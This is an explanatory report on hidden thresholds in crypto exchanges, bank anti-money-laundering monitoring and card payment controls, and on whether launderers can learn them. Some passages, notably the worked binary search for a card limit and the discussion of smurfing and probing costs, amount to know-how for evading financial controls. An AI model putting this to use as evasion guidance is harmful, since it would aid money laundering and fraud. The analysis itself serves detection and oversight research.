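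Her draft has a more specific test. Extstock, an exchange based in the United Kingdom, applied its check at €1,000 whichever currency the customer wanted. Its Ethereum-to-euro trades clustered just below €1,000. Its Ethereum-to-dollar trades clustered around $1,115, which is not a round number but was just below the value of €1,000 at the time. Ethereum-to-Bitcoin trades, to which the check did not apply, showed no cluster near that value. This is good evidence that at least some of Extstock's customers responded to the rule itself, but it covers only one exchange, and the same trades also clustered at round quantities of Ethereum.

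Gemini, another exchange, fits the theory less well. In the draft, Nershi uses it to illustrate strong bunching, with an estimate of 6.38 and a standard error of 1.96. But Gemini is a New York company, and US exchanges had to screen all their customers, so customers should have gained nothing by staying below $1,000. US exchanges as a group showed no significant excess.

Amounts at and above the line can distort the estimates in both directions. Many customers trade exactly $1,000, which triggers the check. These trades raise the fitted curve and make the excess below the line look smaller. Nershi also includes the amounts just above $1,000 in the fit, so if customers have moved trades out of that range, the curve is too low and the excess looks too large.

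### Who is in the excess?

Bunching is a property of a whole distribution, so it can make it fairly certain that some people avoided the line but cannot identify any of them. In the invented example, 330 of the 495 trades just below the line would have been there anyway, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 165.

The bunching also doesn't show people's motives. Nershi accepts in the draft that some customers may avoid screening to protect their privacy, but thinks most people would not take the trouble unless they had something to hide. Screening is free, happens once, and clears the customer for trades of any size afterwards. She compares it with the programme that lets vetted airline passengers through security faster. The comparison understates how much some people dislike giving a copy of their passport to a young company in an industry known for thefts and failures.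 The excess probably includes some criminals, but its size doesn't show how many.

The records contain the time, quantity and price of each trade but do not identify the customer, so outsiders cannot tell how many people are involved or whether anyone split a larger sum. An extra 1,000 trades at $990 could come from 1,000 cautious people or from one person with a computer program.

Nershi argues that the persistence of bunching shows that exchanges failed to look for risky patterns, which international standards require in addition to screening above the line. Lowering the threshold or questioning these customers would probably have reduced bunching. But an exchange could also have reported them confidentially and let them keep trading, which would leave the distribution unchanged. Although the trade data can show that customers were not deterred, they cannot establish whether exchanges were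 monitoring them.

Offenders who stay far below a line are harder still to find. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), which applies the same method to a bank's secret thresholds, explains that most prefer to stay close to the line because smaller deposits mean more of them, and each one takes time or a helper's fee. "Smurfs" are the people who make small deposits for a launderer, sometimes without knowing the purpose. Depositing $100,000 takes 11 visits at up to $9,900 each, or 50 visits at $2,000 each.

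A launderer who accepts the extra cost of depositing only $2,000 at a time looks like the many honest people who deposit that amount. Bunching estimation would miss him, and his deposits might even raise the expected count. It would also miss anyone who reacted to the threshold by taking the money elsewhere. A smooth distribution therefore doesn't prove that a threshold has no effect on criminals.

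### Cash below $10,000

Nershi expects thresholds in banking to produce the same behaviour as those on cryptocurrency exchanges. This is reasonable, but avoiding a threshold is harder with cash. A trader can change the size of an order with a few keystrokes, while the café owner has to divide up banknotes and make another trip. In the United States she also risks prosecution for structuring. The extra effort and legal risk should discourage some people who would happily trade $990 of Bitcoin.

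Banks hold most of the data needed to test the prediction. The government's collection of currency transaction reports (CTRs) helps little because it leaves out most deposits just below $10,000, where any bunching would be.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JevRisk*, use synthetic public data curated by Scotiabank, with 195,789 customers and 212,532 cash deposits and withdrawals, to test a system that rates customers for money-laundering risk. Canadian banks must report cash deposits of $10,000 or more, but these data can't show whether depositors stay below that amount, because any cluster just below it would reflect how somebody generated the numbers. The transactions also have no dates, so they can't show whether a customer spread a sum over several days.

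Suspicious activity reports (SARs) about structuring provide the largest body of real evidence. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash?* (Ruehsen and Murphy, 2024) analysed ten years of them. Banks filed 53% more of these reports per year in 2021 to 2023 than in 2014 to 2019. Money services businesses filed even more than banks over the decade. Their reports peaked in 2021 and fell back to the 2020 level, with about 600,000 expected for 2023.

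These totals include deposits just under $10,000, but also transactions below other record-keeping thresholds, customers who change or cancel a transaction to avoid the rules, and customers who ask suspicious questions about them. A person who hears about the CTR and leaves the bank without making a deposit can therefore be counted.

Ruehsen and Murphy link the increase to the Covid-19 pandemic. They argue that before the pandemic, many launderers mixed criminal cash with the takings of restaurants and other cash businesses, a practice called commingling. A criminal who owned a busy café could deposit $12,000 and accept the CTR, because the money had a plausible source. When such businesses closed in spring 2020, he had to deposit the cash in smaller amounts through other people's accounts. The timing fits, since reports from banks jumped in April 2020 and statistical tests place a lasting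 shift in the summer. To explain why the banks' figures stayed high after the reopening, they point out that some businesses had closed for good and others had moved customers to electronic payment.

If Ruehsen and Murphy are right, some launderers with a business as cover did not need to stay below $10,000. But the number of SARs could also have risen for other reasons. Ruehsen and Murphy concede that banks may have searched harder for structuring, but doubt that this alone could explain a 53% increase. They have no separate measure of how hard banks searched. Higher prices may also have pushed more honest takings into the range that monitoring systems flag.

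Prosecutions are stronger evidence of motive, because the government must prove that the defendant meant to evade the report. Between 2009 and 2014 the Justice Department prosecuted 787 structuring cases with 1,126 defendants, according to a department spokesman's figures published in the Lincoln Daily News. These cases leave no serious doubt that some people deliberately keep their transactions below the line.

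These cases are a poor guide to how many people keep their transactions below the line. There are perhaps 130 to 160 a year, while the country's banks and other businesses report suspected structuring hundreds of thousands of times a year. Much of the gap may reflect investigators' priorities. Ruehsen and Murphy cite a claim that many investigators have become reluctant to open structuring cases, partly because the time a bank records for a deposit can differ from the time it was made. Investigators also rely heavily on banks' SARs to build these cases, so the cases are not independent of the SARs.

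Studying only customers a bank has flagged would introduce a similar bias. If the bank's software flags people who deposit between $7,000 and $10,000, the flagged group will contain many such deposits even if no customer is trying to stay below $10,000. The risk labels in the Scotiabank data are also the bank's own judgements of its customers, not proof of crime.

Measuring this properly would require the dates and amounts of all cash deposits at a bank, including those of customers it never suspected. FinCEN may already hold similar data for one type of business, because its border orders require money services businesses in some areas to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Researchers could use those reports to compare the number of transactions at $9,500 with the number at $10,500. The reports would not show whether customers avoid the new $1,000 line, because transactions below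 it go unreported.

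## How do the hidden limits in card payments and bank monitoring work?

Most hidden limits on card payments either cap how much a customer can spend or how often they can use a card within a certain period, or set a cut-off for a fraud score. Several companies can apply such limits to the same payment, and the customer usually can't tell which one refused it. Banks use similar calculations to look for money laundering, but a deposit that exceeds the limit normally goes through and sets off an alert.

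### Who can refuse a payment

Suppose the café owner orders her $900 coffee grinder from a shop's website. The shop sends her card details to a payment processor, a company that handles payments for many merchants. The processor sends the payment request through the acquirer, the shop's bank, to a card network such as Visa. The network forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave the café owner her card.

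| Company | What it can see | Limits it can set |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The order and earlier payments to the same shop | Rules on amounts, countries or repeated attempts |
| Processor | Payments to all the merchants it serves | A cut-off on a fraud score, and caps on repeated attempts |
| Acquirer | The payments its merchants take | A cap on what each merchant may process |
| Network | Payments between all the issuers and merchants it connects | Maximum fraud and dispute rates for merchants |
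| Issuer | The customer's balance and her card payments at every shop | Caps on amounts and counts, and a cut-off on a fraud score |

Merchants see the least payment activity. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists what a merchant can count through Stripe, a large payment processor, including payments per card, email address or IP address in the past hour, day or week. These counts cover only payments to that merchant, so a thief who uses a stolen card once at each of 20 shops looks like a new customer to all of them.

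The network and the issuer are better placed to notice the thief. Visa scores every transaction on its network and sends the score to the issuer within the authorisation request. According to Visa's marketing material, each score is based on more than 500 attributes, with up to two years of the account's history. The issuer decides how to use the score, and can combine it with over 70 other transaction details in its own rules for declining payments.

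A payment processor can also refuse a payment before the request reaches the issuer. By default, Stripe blocks payments it rates as high risk without sending them to the card network. If this happens to the café owner and she phones her bank, the bank can't explain the refusal because it never received the request.

### Counting payments in a moving window

A velocity limit can combine a cap on the number of payments with a cap on their total value. Let *N* be the maximum number and *A* the maximum total. If the bank has already approved *n* payments worth *S* within the window, it approves a new payment of amount *a* only if

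*n* + 1 ≤ *N* and *S* + *a* ≤ *A*.

Take a card with a cap of five payments or $1,000 in 24 hours, whichever the customer reaches first.

| Time | Payment | Number, with this one | Total, with this one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | $220 | 1 | $220 | Approved |
| Monday 11:00 | $220 | 2 | $440 | Approved |
| Monday 13:00 | $220 | 3 | $660 | Approved |
| Monday 15:00 | $220 | 4 | $880 | Approved |
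| Monday 17:00 | $220 | 5 | $1,100 | Refused |
| Tuesday 9:01 | $220 | 4 | $880 | Approved |

The fifth payment is within the cap on the number of payments but would exceed the cap on their total. By Tuesday at 9:01 the first payment is more than 24 hours old and no longer counts, so the same purchase passes. A payment of $100 on Monday at 17:00 would also have passed, since it would have brought the total to only $980. But because it would have been the fifth payment, the bank would then have refused any further payment, however small, until the next morning.

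The example assumes that refused payments don't count towards the limit. If they did, Monday's refused payment would still be in the window at 9:01 on Tuesday, and the bank would refuse Tuesday's payment too. Refused payments also don't count at Cross River, a US bank that supports other companies' card programmes, according to its *Velocity controls*.

Some card programmes reset their spending count at midnight instead of using a moving window. A customer with a $1,000 daily cap could then spend $1,000 at 23:55 and another $1,000 ten minutes later. *Velocity Spend Rules*, from the card platform GiveCard, explains that GiveCard accepts this because its staff found calendar periods more predictable and far easier to explain to cardholders. That reason only makes sense for a limit the customer is supposed to know about.

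Businesses that issue cards through Lithic can use either kind of window, according to Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules*. They can apply a limit to each card separately or to all the cards on an account together. A customer with two cards can spend $1,000 a day if the limit is $500 per card, but only $500 if it is $500 per account. A business can also count only certain purchases, or only cash withdrawals, so the dollar amount alone doesn't define the limit. The name of the period can mislead too, since the "monthly" limit in Lithic's *Spend Limits* covers only about the last 25 days.

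The cap can also differ between customers. Mastercard's *Usage Limits* describes limits that an issuer sets as a percentage of the customer's past spending, and limits that it changes for a single card. In one example, a customer with a €300 limit on cash withdrawals asks for €600 for a month, and for €900 on one day within that month. The system returns to the lower limits automatically. A customer who makes such a request knows that there is a limit, and probably knows how high it is.

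Processors use similar counts to catch carding, in which criminals test large numbers of stolen card details to see which still work. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules* gives an example rule that rejects attempts to verify a card, starting with the seventh from the same email address within 15 minutes. Unlike Cross River's limit, this rule has to count attempts that fail for other reasons, because most of a carder's attempts probably do. PayPal advises merchants to begin with a rule that only sends them an email, so they can see whom it would affect before rejecting anyone.

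### The same arithmetic in bank monitoring

The bank examiners' example of a filter also uses a sum over a moving window, in this case $30,000 in smaller cash transactions within 15 days. If the café owner deposits $3,000 every weekday, starting on a Monday, she reaches $30,000 on the second Friday with her tenth deposit, which the bank accepts like the other nine.

Such a long window would be impractical for refusing card payments, because an honest customer who reached the cap might have to wait days to use her card again. An alert doesn't stop her from banking, so the bank can look back over weeks. A velocity limit stops affecting her once enough payments have left the window, but an alert stays open until an employee reviews it, even if she deposits nothing for the next month.

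### Scores and cut-offs

A velocity limit can refuse a payment that looks normal, because it is based only on counts and amounts. A fraud score combines many other facts about the payment. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a model that gives each payment a score from 0 to 99, using hundreds of factors and data from all the businesses Stripe serves. By default, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk, and 75 or above means high risk.

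These cut-offs are public, but they don't tell a customer how much she can spend. Suppose a much simpler model gives a regular customer 10 points and a new customer with a foreign card 40, then adds one point for every $20 of the purchase. The processor blocks scores of 75 or above. During an attack on the shop, it lowers the cut-off to 65.

| Customer | Lowest amount blocked, normally | Lowest amount blocked, during an attack |
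|---|---|---|
| Regular customer | $1,300 | $1,100 |
| New customer, foreign card | $700 | $500 |

On either day, the $900 grinder would go through for the regular customer but not for the new one. Only one cut-off applies at a time, but it produces a different effective threshold for each kind of customer. A real model may have no such threshold. A large order might be normal for a furniture shop, while a $1 payment might look like a test of a stolen card, so a customer could pass with $300 and fail with $1.

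Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes "dynamic risk thresholds", which lower the cut-off during an attack to block additional risky payments until the attack is over. Merchants can also choose between three general settings, which favour protection, revenue or a balance of the two. Stripe is retiring the standard rule that blocks payments based on the 0–99 risk score described above and replacing it with controls that use separate models. The published figure of 75 is therefore a poor guide to which payments a particular shop will refuse.

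Other processors give merchants a similar choice. Merchants using Adyen can change the cut-off above which the system blocks a payment, except in the model that detects bot attacks, according to Adyen's *How do I adjust my fraud risk blocking threshold?* As with money-laundering alerts, the choice involves a trade-off between missed crimes and false positives. Stripe advises issuers to base their thresholds on tests with their own data and on their tolerance for risk. A shop with thin profit margins might accept more false positives than one that can afford to lose an occasional order, so a customer making the same purchase at both shops would face different thresholds.

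Some of the variation is deliberately random. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform. According to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, a merchant can also introduce a new rule gradually, for instance by blocking only 5% of matching payments. Two customers who make the same purchase can then get different results by chance. Retries of the same payment get the same result as the original, so a blocked customer can't get through by trying again.

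### Limits on card payments that anyone can look up

Card payments also have public limits. Banks in the European Union must normally check a payer's identity with at least two independent factors, such as the card and its PIN, but small payments can be exempt from this check, called strong customer authentication. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards, limits exempt contactless payments in shops to €50 each, and to either €150 in total or five consecutive payments since the last check. For online payments, the limits are €30 each, and either €100 in total or five consecutive payments.

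The regulation's "or" lets the bank choose which limit to use. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that advises on these standards, says that a bank applies either the limit on the amount or the limit on the number of payments, but not both. If the café owner were a customer in France and her bank counted payments, she could make five of €50 without a PIN, for a total of €250. If it counted euros, she could make 20 payments of €5. She could read both limits in the regulation and still not know which one her bank used. Assuming the stricter one would not help her much either, because the bank may ask for a PIN earlier than the regulation requires.

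The UK had the same structure with higher figures. According to Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits*, the maximum was £100 for each payment, with a cumulative limit of £300 or five consecutive payments. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms, replaced these limits with a more flexible exemption on 19 March 2026. Its guidance, described in A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document* (2026), lets a firm skip the check on any contactless payment it reasonably identifies as low risk.

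According to Mondaq's *Contactless payments*, firms may set their own limits based on a customer's location, usual spending, and the number and amounts of recent payments. They should also monitor their fraud rates, since a significant rise could mean that they are skipping the check on payments that aren't low risk. When the FCA announced its decision, it expected most firms to keep their existing limits for the time being, as Lewis Silkin's *Banks to have greater flexibility when setting future contactless limits* (2025) reports. The FCA also encouraged firms to let customers choose their own limit or turn contactless payments off.

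The change makes the UK's contactless limits less public in one respect. Before March 2026, customers of any bank could look up the maximum in the rules. Now they have to rely on what their own bank tells them, and if the bank adjusts the limit to a customer's behaviour, it may have no single figure to give.

Card networks publish a different kind of threshold, which applies to merchants. Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for payments made without the card present, such as online purchases:

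ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

A merchant in the United States, Canada, the European Union or the Asia-Pacific region has an excessive ratio if its fraud reports and disputes in a month number at least 1,500 and equal at least 1.5% of its settled payments. The percentage threshold was 2.2% until 1 April 2026. An online shop with 100,000 settled payments, 1,000 fraud reports and 700 disputes in a month has a ratio of 1.7%, which was acceptable in March 2026 but not in April. A small shop with 5,000 payments and 200 reports and disputes has a ratio of 4%, but stays outside the programme because 200 is below the 1,500 minimum.

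The current figure for other regions is less clear. In Visa's fact sheet, it remains 2.2% for central Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com, lists 1.5% for everywhere except the Middle East and North Africa.

Acquirers have stricter thresholds because Visa counts all their merchants together. A ratio of 0.5% puts an acquirer above the standard, and 0.7% is excessive. The merchant threshold applies only when the acquirer's ratio is below both. Visa has a separate threshold for merchants whose sites criminals use to test card numbers. It applies when these tests make up at least 20% of a merchant's authorisation requests and number at least 300,000 in a month.

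Mastercard's comparable programme starts at 100 disputed payments a month, according to a secondary source, Beancount's blog post *Visa and Mastercard Just Tightened Chargeback Monitoring Again*.

Visa has good reason to publish its thresholds, since it wants merchants to stay below them. A merchant can lower its ratio by settling complaints before they become formal disputes, because Visa generally excludes complaints the merchant resolves early. This avoids the threshold, but it's also roughly what the programme is for. A less welcome response is also possible. The formula counts payments and ignores their value, so a merchant could dilute its ratio by splitting sales into many small payments, much as a depositor splits cash.

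### Why companies withhold the details

Companies mostly publish details about how their systems work. Processors explain their scores and rules at length because merchants have to use them, but a cardholder can't look up the setting that a particular merchant or bank has chosen.

A US bank that keeps the details of a debit-card limit secret under Regulation E must tell the customer, when she signs up for the service or before the first transfer, that limits exist, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.7 Initial disclosures*. The regulation's model wording, which CustomsMobile reprints, states that "for security reasons" there are limits on the number of transfers customers can make, but doesn't give the number.

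That wording covers only the number of transfers, but BankersOnline's *Can you avoid listing transfer limitations in Reg E disclosures?* advises that a bank may use similar wording for dollar amounts. It also warns that customers "can become very unhappy" when the bank refuses a purchase because of a limit they didn't know about. The regulator's formal standard is high, since secrecy must be essential, but the advice treats secrecy more as a choice that the bank has to weigh against complaints.

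Stripe's *Card declines* says that issuers also withhold the specifics of a refusal from merchants and discuss them only with the cardholder, for "privacy and security reasons". Privacy is a good reason not to tell a shop that a customer is short of money, but it doesn't explain why a limit should be kept from the cardholder herself. The case for that depends on security alone, and none of these documents offers evidence that the secrecy reduces fraud.

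Merchants can also be subject to fraud rules they can't read. Many small sellers take payments through a platform, such as an online marketplace, which can manage their fraud controls through Stripe. If the platform keeps sole control of them, sellers can see that one of its rules blocked a payment but can't read the rule, so they know little more than the customer does about why the payment failed.

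### What a decline code reveals

An issuer that refuses a payment sends back a short code. Stripe's *A complete list of card decline codes* includes 61 for a payment above the approved amount limit, 65 for one above a withdrawal limit, and 59 for suspected fraud. Code 64 means the transaction fails an anti-money-laundering requirement. The most common kind of answer is less specific. Stripe's *Credit card declines* describes code 05, "do not honour", as a catch-all that gives no reason.

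Processors translate these codes into their own. Stripe has 50 for card payments and describes a dozen of them as refusals for an unknown reason. Its list also includes what merchants should pass on.

| Stripe's code | Stripe's description | What the customer should hear |
|---|---|---|
| `card_velocity_exceeded` | She has exceeded her balance, credit limit or transaction amount limit | To contact the issuer |
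| `withdrawal_count_limit_exceeded` | She has exceeded her balance or credit limit | To pay in another way |
| `do_not_honor` | Unknown reason | To contact the issuer |
| `fraudulent` | Stripe suspects fraud | The same as for a generic decline |
| `stolen_card` | Somebody has reported the card stolen | The same as for a generic decline |
| `generic_decline` | Unknown reason, or Stripe blocked the payment | To contact the issuer |

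Even the codes that name a limit give few details about it. The name `card_velocity_exceeded` suggests a velocity limit, but the description also covers an empty account. The second code in the table has a name that refers to a number of withdrawals, but its description doesn't mention one. Neither gives the cap, the length of the window or the time when the customer can try again. If the café owner's payment for the grinder fails with `card_velocity_exceeded`, the shop can't tell her whether to wait until tomorrow, buy a cheaper grinder or move money into the account.

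The instruction to disguise suspected fraud as a generic decline makes sense when the customer is a thief, who would otherwise learn that the card is no longer useful. But an honest customer gets the same message whether her bank declined the payment for a technical reason or Stripe suspected her of fraud. Stripe advises merchants to send her to her card issuer in both cases, although the issuer can explain the refusal only if it declined the payment itself.

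Stripe discloses more about one of its own limits. When a card has been declined too many times, the merchant gets an error called `card_decline_rate_limit_exceeded`, and Stripe's *Error codes* says that the merchant can try the card again after 24 hours. Stripe doesn't disclose how many declines trigger the error, but an honest customer at least knows how long to wait. How much a fraudster can work out from repeated refusals depends on what else the system counts.

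## Can a hidden threshold stay hidden?

A hidden threshold can stay hidden if nothing visible happens when somebody crosses it. If the control refuses the transaction immediately, somebody can find the limit in a few attempts, unless those attempts are slow, unreliable or risky. Staff, shared software and official documents can also reveal a threshold. Nobody knows how often launderers learn one. A test at the Danish bank Spar Nord found no sign that launderers had done so, but it could have missed a small leak.

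### Leaks from people, software and documents

The employees who set a bank's alert thresholds know them, and those who review alerts can probably infer them from the smallest transactions they see. *Searching for Smurfs* cites cases involving Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Danske Bank's Estonian business as a reason to worry about leaked thresholds. Criminals do recruit bank employees. According to FinCEN, a TD Bank employee took bribes in 2021 to help launder drug money, but the help it describes was opening accounts, some of them for shell companies. An employee who can open accounts may be more useful to a launderer than one who knows a threshold.

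Banks that buy the same monitoring software can end up with the same thresholds. In *Action needed in response to common control failings* (2021), a letter to the heads of British retail banks, the FCA complained that some firms used arbitrary thresholds, often the vendor's "off-the-shelf" calibration. It objected because these settings might not suit a bank's customers. A default is also harder to keep secret, because anyone who learns it at one bank, including an employee who later changes jobs, also knows the threshold at every other bank that kept the default.

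Enforcement documents can reveal how a bank used to monitor transactions without revealing its current thresholds. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against U.S. Bank disclosed that the bank's software, Searchspace, ran 22 rules, that the bank had capped the alerts from the six busiest rules, and that an account that had triggered an alert could not trigger another for 90 days. The published description of these rules gives no dollar thresholds, and the bank had dropped the caps in 2014.

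Research can leak thresholds too. *Searching for Smurfs* uses a real bank's data, but its graphs show only simulated transactions, because even a rescaled graph of the real ones might help someone work out which type of transaction the bank was watching.

### What refusals reveal

Suppose a card system approves every payment up to a fixed limit and refuses anything larger. The limit is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,000, and each value is equally likely. Somebody who tries to pay $501 learns which half of the range contains the limit. If the system approves, the limit is between $501 and $1,000, and if it refuses, the limit is $500 or less. Each further attempt in the middle of the remaining range halves it again:

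1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten answers, only one value is left. In general, *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^*k* possibilities, which is only 512 for nine answers and 1,024 for ten.

Choosing a more exact limit hardly helps, because 20 answers are enough to find it among a million possible values. People also tend to choose round numbers. If the limit is almost certainly a multiple of $50, there are 20 candidates and five answers are enough. Somebody who only wants to stay below the limit doesn't need its exact value, and four answers narrow it to a range of at most $63.

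The example assumes that every answer is immediate, truthful and free, and that a refusal can have only one cause. Real card payments rarely meet all these conditions. As the decline codes showed, an issuer may refuse a payment without saying whether the customer exceeded a limit or ran out of money. With a velocity limit, each approved attempt uses up part of the cap, which changes what the next answer means.

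### Making the answers less useful

The café owner learns nothing from a silent alert. She might learn something if an employee phoned her about a deposit afterwards, but only slowly. If she had to wait 30 days for the result of each deposit, testing ten in sequence would take 300 days. She could save time by making many deposits at once, but she would then need far more than ten, and every one above the threshold would raise an alert.

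Card issuers have to refuse a fraudulent payment at once, but they can make refusals less informative by adding randomness. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, so the chance that ten answers lead to the right value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Trying each amount three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance to about 75%, but would take 30 attempts. Repeating an amount helps only if each retry gets a fresh random answer, which isn't the case with Stripe's randomised rules.

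If a bank randomly refused one payment in ten, an honest customer well below the limit would have payments refused for no reason. The bank could instead vary the limit, say by choosing a new figure between $900 and $1,100 every day. Nobody could then learn tomorrow's exact limit, but anyone who had discovered the range could always avoid it by staying under $900. Random variation in silent alerts affects honest customers less, since a mistaken alert has no effect on them unless the bank follows it up.

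Changing a threshold makes knowledge of the old one useless. If each answer takes 30 days and the bank changes the threshold every six months, the 300-day search never finishes. But some banks have left their systems alone for years. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* quotes the Justice Department's finding that TD Bank made no material changes to its existing monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. The FCA fined HSBC £63.9 million for eight years of weaknesses in its monitoring, including a failure to test and update its settings properly. Anyone who had learned one of these banks' thresholds could probably have used it for a long time.

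U.S. Bank's caps may have accidentally made its thresholds less predictable. If a bank reviews only the 100 most suspicious transactions each month, the score that triggers a review depends on what other customers do that month, so even the bank doesn't know it in advance. But capping reviews is a bad way to keep a threshold secret, because the bank can miss suspicious activity. When U.S. Bank re-examined mostly six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it found that suppressed alerts had kept it from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity.

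Probing also risks getting the account closed. If each attempt carries a 5% chance of closure, the prober has a 40% chance of losing the account within ten attempts and a 79% chance within 30. Randomness adds to this risk because the prober needs more attempts to get a reliable answer. The risk is a weaker deterrent when someone else bears it. A launderer can send smurfs to make the deposits, and may lose little if the bank closes a smurf's account.

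### The test at Spar Nord

*Searching for Smurfs* (latest version 2025) uses data from Spar Nord, a bank with about 440,000 clients, to test whether launderers had learned its alert thresholds. Rasmus Jensen, who worked at the bank, wrote the paper with Joras Ferwerda and Christian Wewer. They reasoned that launderers who knew a threshold would split larger sums into amounts just below it, a practice the paper calls smurfing.

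The researchers examined two types of transaction in 2019, about 50,000 of type A and 250,000 of type B. Each type had its own threshold and its own group of customers. The bank did not let the researchers disclose what the types were.

They used a form of bunching estimation that works with the logarithm of each amount, because the bank's transactions roughly follow a bell curve on that scale. Unlike Nershi, they counted both the excess below the threshold and the transactions missing above it:

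*ζ* = (observed − expected share below) + (expected − observed share above)

If the range below the threshold has an excess of 0.8% of all transactions compared with what was expected, and the range above it has a shortfall of 0.4%, *ζ* is 1.2%. For a hypothetical threshold of $10,000 and amounts distributed like the bank's, the lower range would start at roughly $5,000, and the upper range would end at roughly $20,000, $40,000 or $80,000, depending on the version of the test. The researchers used only the first two versions for type A because it had very few large transactions. They then resampled the data 10,000 times and counted a result as evidence of smurfing only if *ζ* was above zero in at least 95% of the samples.

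To find out how much smurfing this could detect, the researchers generated artificial transactions that resembled the bank's. They then removed 0.1% or 0.5% of the transactions, all from above the threshold, and replaced each with smaller ones below it. In the type A data, for example, the 0.1% came to 49 transactions, which were replaced with 106 smaller ones.

| Artificial data | Share of transactions split | Versions of the test that detected it |
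|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.1% | None of 2 |
| Type A | 0.5% | Both |
| Type B | 0.1% | 2 of 3 |
| Type B | 0.5% | All 3 |

On the real data, no version detected smurfing. Type B with the narrowest range came closest, with a *ζ* of 0.12% and a lower confidence limit of −0.01%, just short of the researchers' standard. The other two estimates for type B were negative.

The result for type B is fairly reassuring. If launderers had been splitting 0.5% of these transactions, or about 1,250 a year, to stay just below the threshold, the test would probably have detected it, but it could easily have missed a few dozen.

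The type A result is weaker than the simulations suggest. The two estimates on the real data were −0.97% and −3.22%, so there were fewer transactions below the threshold, or more above it, than the curve predicted. Smurfing can't explain this, because it adds transactions below the threshold. The estimates were also negative (−0.53% and −1.40%) at a made-up threshold that no launderer had a reason to avoid, so the curve probably fits these transactions poorly. In the artificial data, splitting 0.5% of transactions raised the wider estimate by about 1.5 percentage points. The real data could contain the same amount of smurfing and still give an estimate well below zero.

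### When the bank retired a threshold

Spar Nord stopped using the type A threshold in 2020 or 2021, so the researchers could run a second test. They compared all type A transactions from the last month before the change with those from the same period a year later. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two samples in the share of transactions below any given amount. The *p*-value was 0.26, meaning that if the underlying distribution had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Two months of data gave almost the same result.

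Longer periods did show significant differences, which the researchers attribute to Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown. This is plausible because the pandemic changed how people paid for many things. But if the lockdown explains them, only the two short comparisons remain, and these could detect only large changes. If type A was about as common as in 2019, each one-month sample had about 4,200 transactions, and only a difference of about three percentage points or more would have been significant. In the artificial data, splitting 0.5% of type A transactions changes the share below the threshold by only about half a percentage point.

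The comparison also assumes that launderers would have noticed the change. Those who knew the old threshold but did not know the bank had retired it would have kept splitting their transactions as before. The two samples would then look alike even though the threshold had leaked.

*Searching for Smurfs* acknowledges that its two main assumptions are untested, namely that launderers don't split the very largest transactions and that they have a reason to stay just below the threshold. The second is open to doubt at Spar Nord, because the bank doesn't flag every transaction above its thresholds, and other rules flag some below them. A launderer who knew a threshold but feared those other rules might stay far below it, where the test wouldn't find him.

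The study also covers only one Danish bank in one year, and outsiders can't check it because the data are confidential. A bank that discovered a leak would have good reason to change the threshold and say nothing, so published results may be more reassuring than unpublished ones. But the researchers have released their code, so other banks and supervisors can run the same test on their own transaction data.

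### Checking below the threshold by hand

A bank can also have its investigators review individual cases just below a threshold. U.S. Bank did this until April 2012. According to FinCEN, the bank's staff concluded in November 2011 that half of the transactions they had reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the share of tested transactions that deserved a SAR at between 25% and 80%. These rates are far above the estimate for ordinary alarms, nearly all of which can be false positives.

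This doesn't mean that customers had discovered the thresholds, which may have been so high that launderers could stay below them without trying. U.S. Bank limited its alerts to what its staff could handle, and as late as 2012 it had only 30 investigators. To detect a leak, the bank would have needed to compare the number of transactions just below each threshold with the number just above it, as the Spar Nord researchers did.

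Some employees wanted the bank to lower the thresholds, but it stopped the tests instead. Managers also hid the caps, which the bank used to set the thresholds, from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The caps were in place from at least 2009 until 2014.

### A simulated launderer

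Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, simulate a launderer who learns the threshold. They mainly study how to persuade competing banks to share accurate warnings, but they also test how well different detection policies work when the launderer adapts.

They used a synthetic data set from IBM with 1.4 million transactions over ten days, of which less than 1% are illicit. They trained a model on the first eight days to give each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1. On the last two days, a simulated regulator froze accounts with a score of 0.5 or higher. The launderer took the lowest score among the frozen accounts as his estimate of the threshold, then split his transactions or made fewer of them to avoid being frozen again. Both changes had a cost:

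cost = (*α* − 1)² + (1 − *β*)²

*α* is the factor by which the launderer splits transactions, and *β* is the fraction of his original frequency that he keeps. Against the fixed threshold, he chose *α* = 2.3 and *β* = 0.65, at a cost of 1.81. Detection was 13.7% worse than against a launderer who didn't adapt. On the ninth day, for instance, the model scored 0.413 instead of 0.474 for ranking illicit transactions above honest ones, where 1 would be perfect.

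Ni and colleagues' preferred policy gives banks credit for early and accurate warnings. Under its strongest version, the launderer barely changed his behaviour and detection became only 1.2% worse. They also derive an upper limit on how far this policy can fall behind the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. One term in that limit is *δT*(1 − *γ*)², where *T* is the number of periods, *δ* is the delay before the launderer reacts, and *γ* is the weight the policy carries over from one period to the next. With *γ* = 0.9 this term equals 0.01*δT*, so the permitted shortfall grows steadily but slowly over time. It also grows with the delay, so the formula doesn't support the claim that delaying a launderer's information protects the bank.

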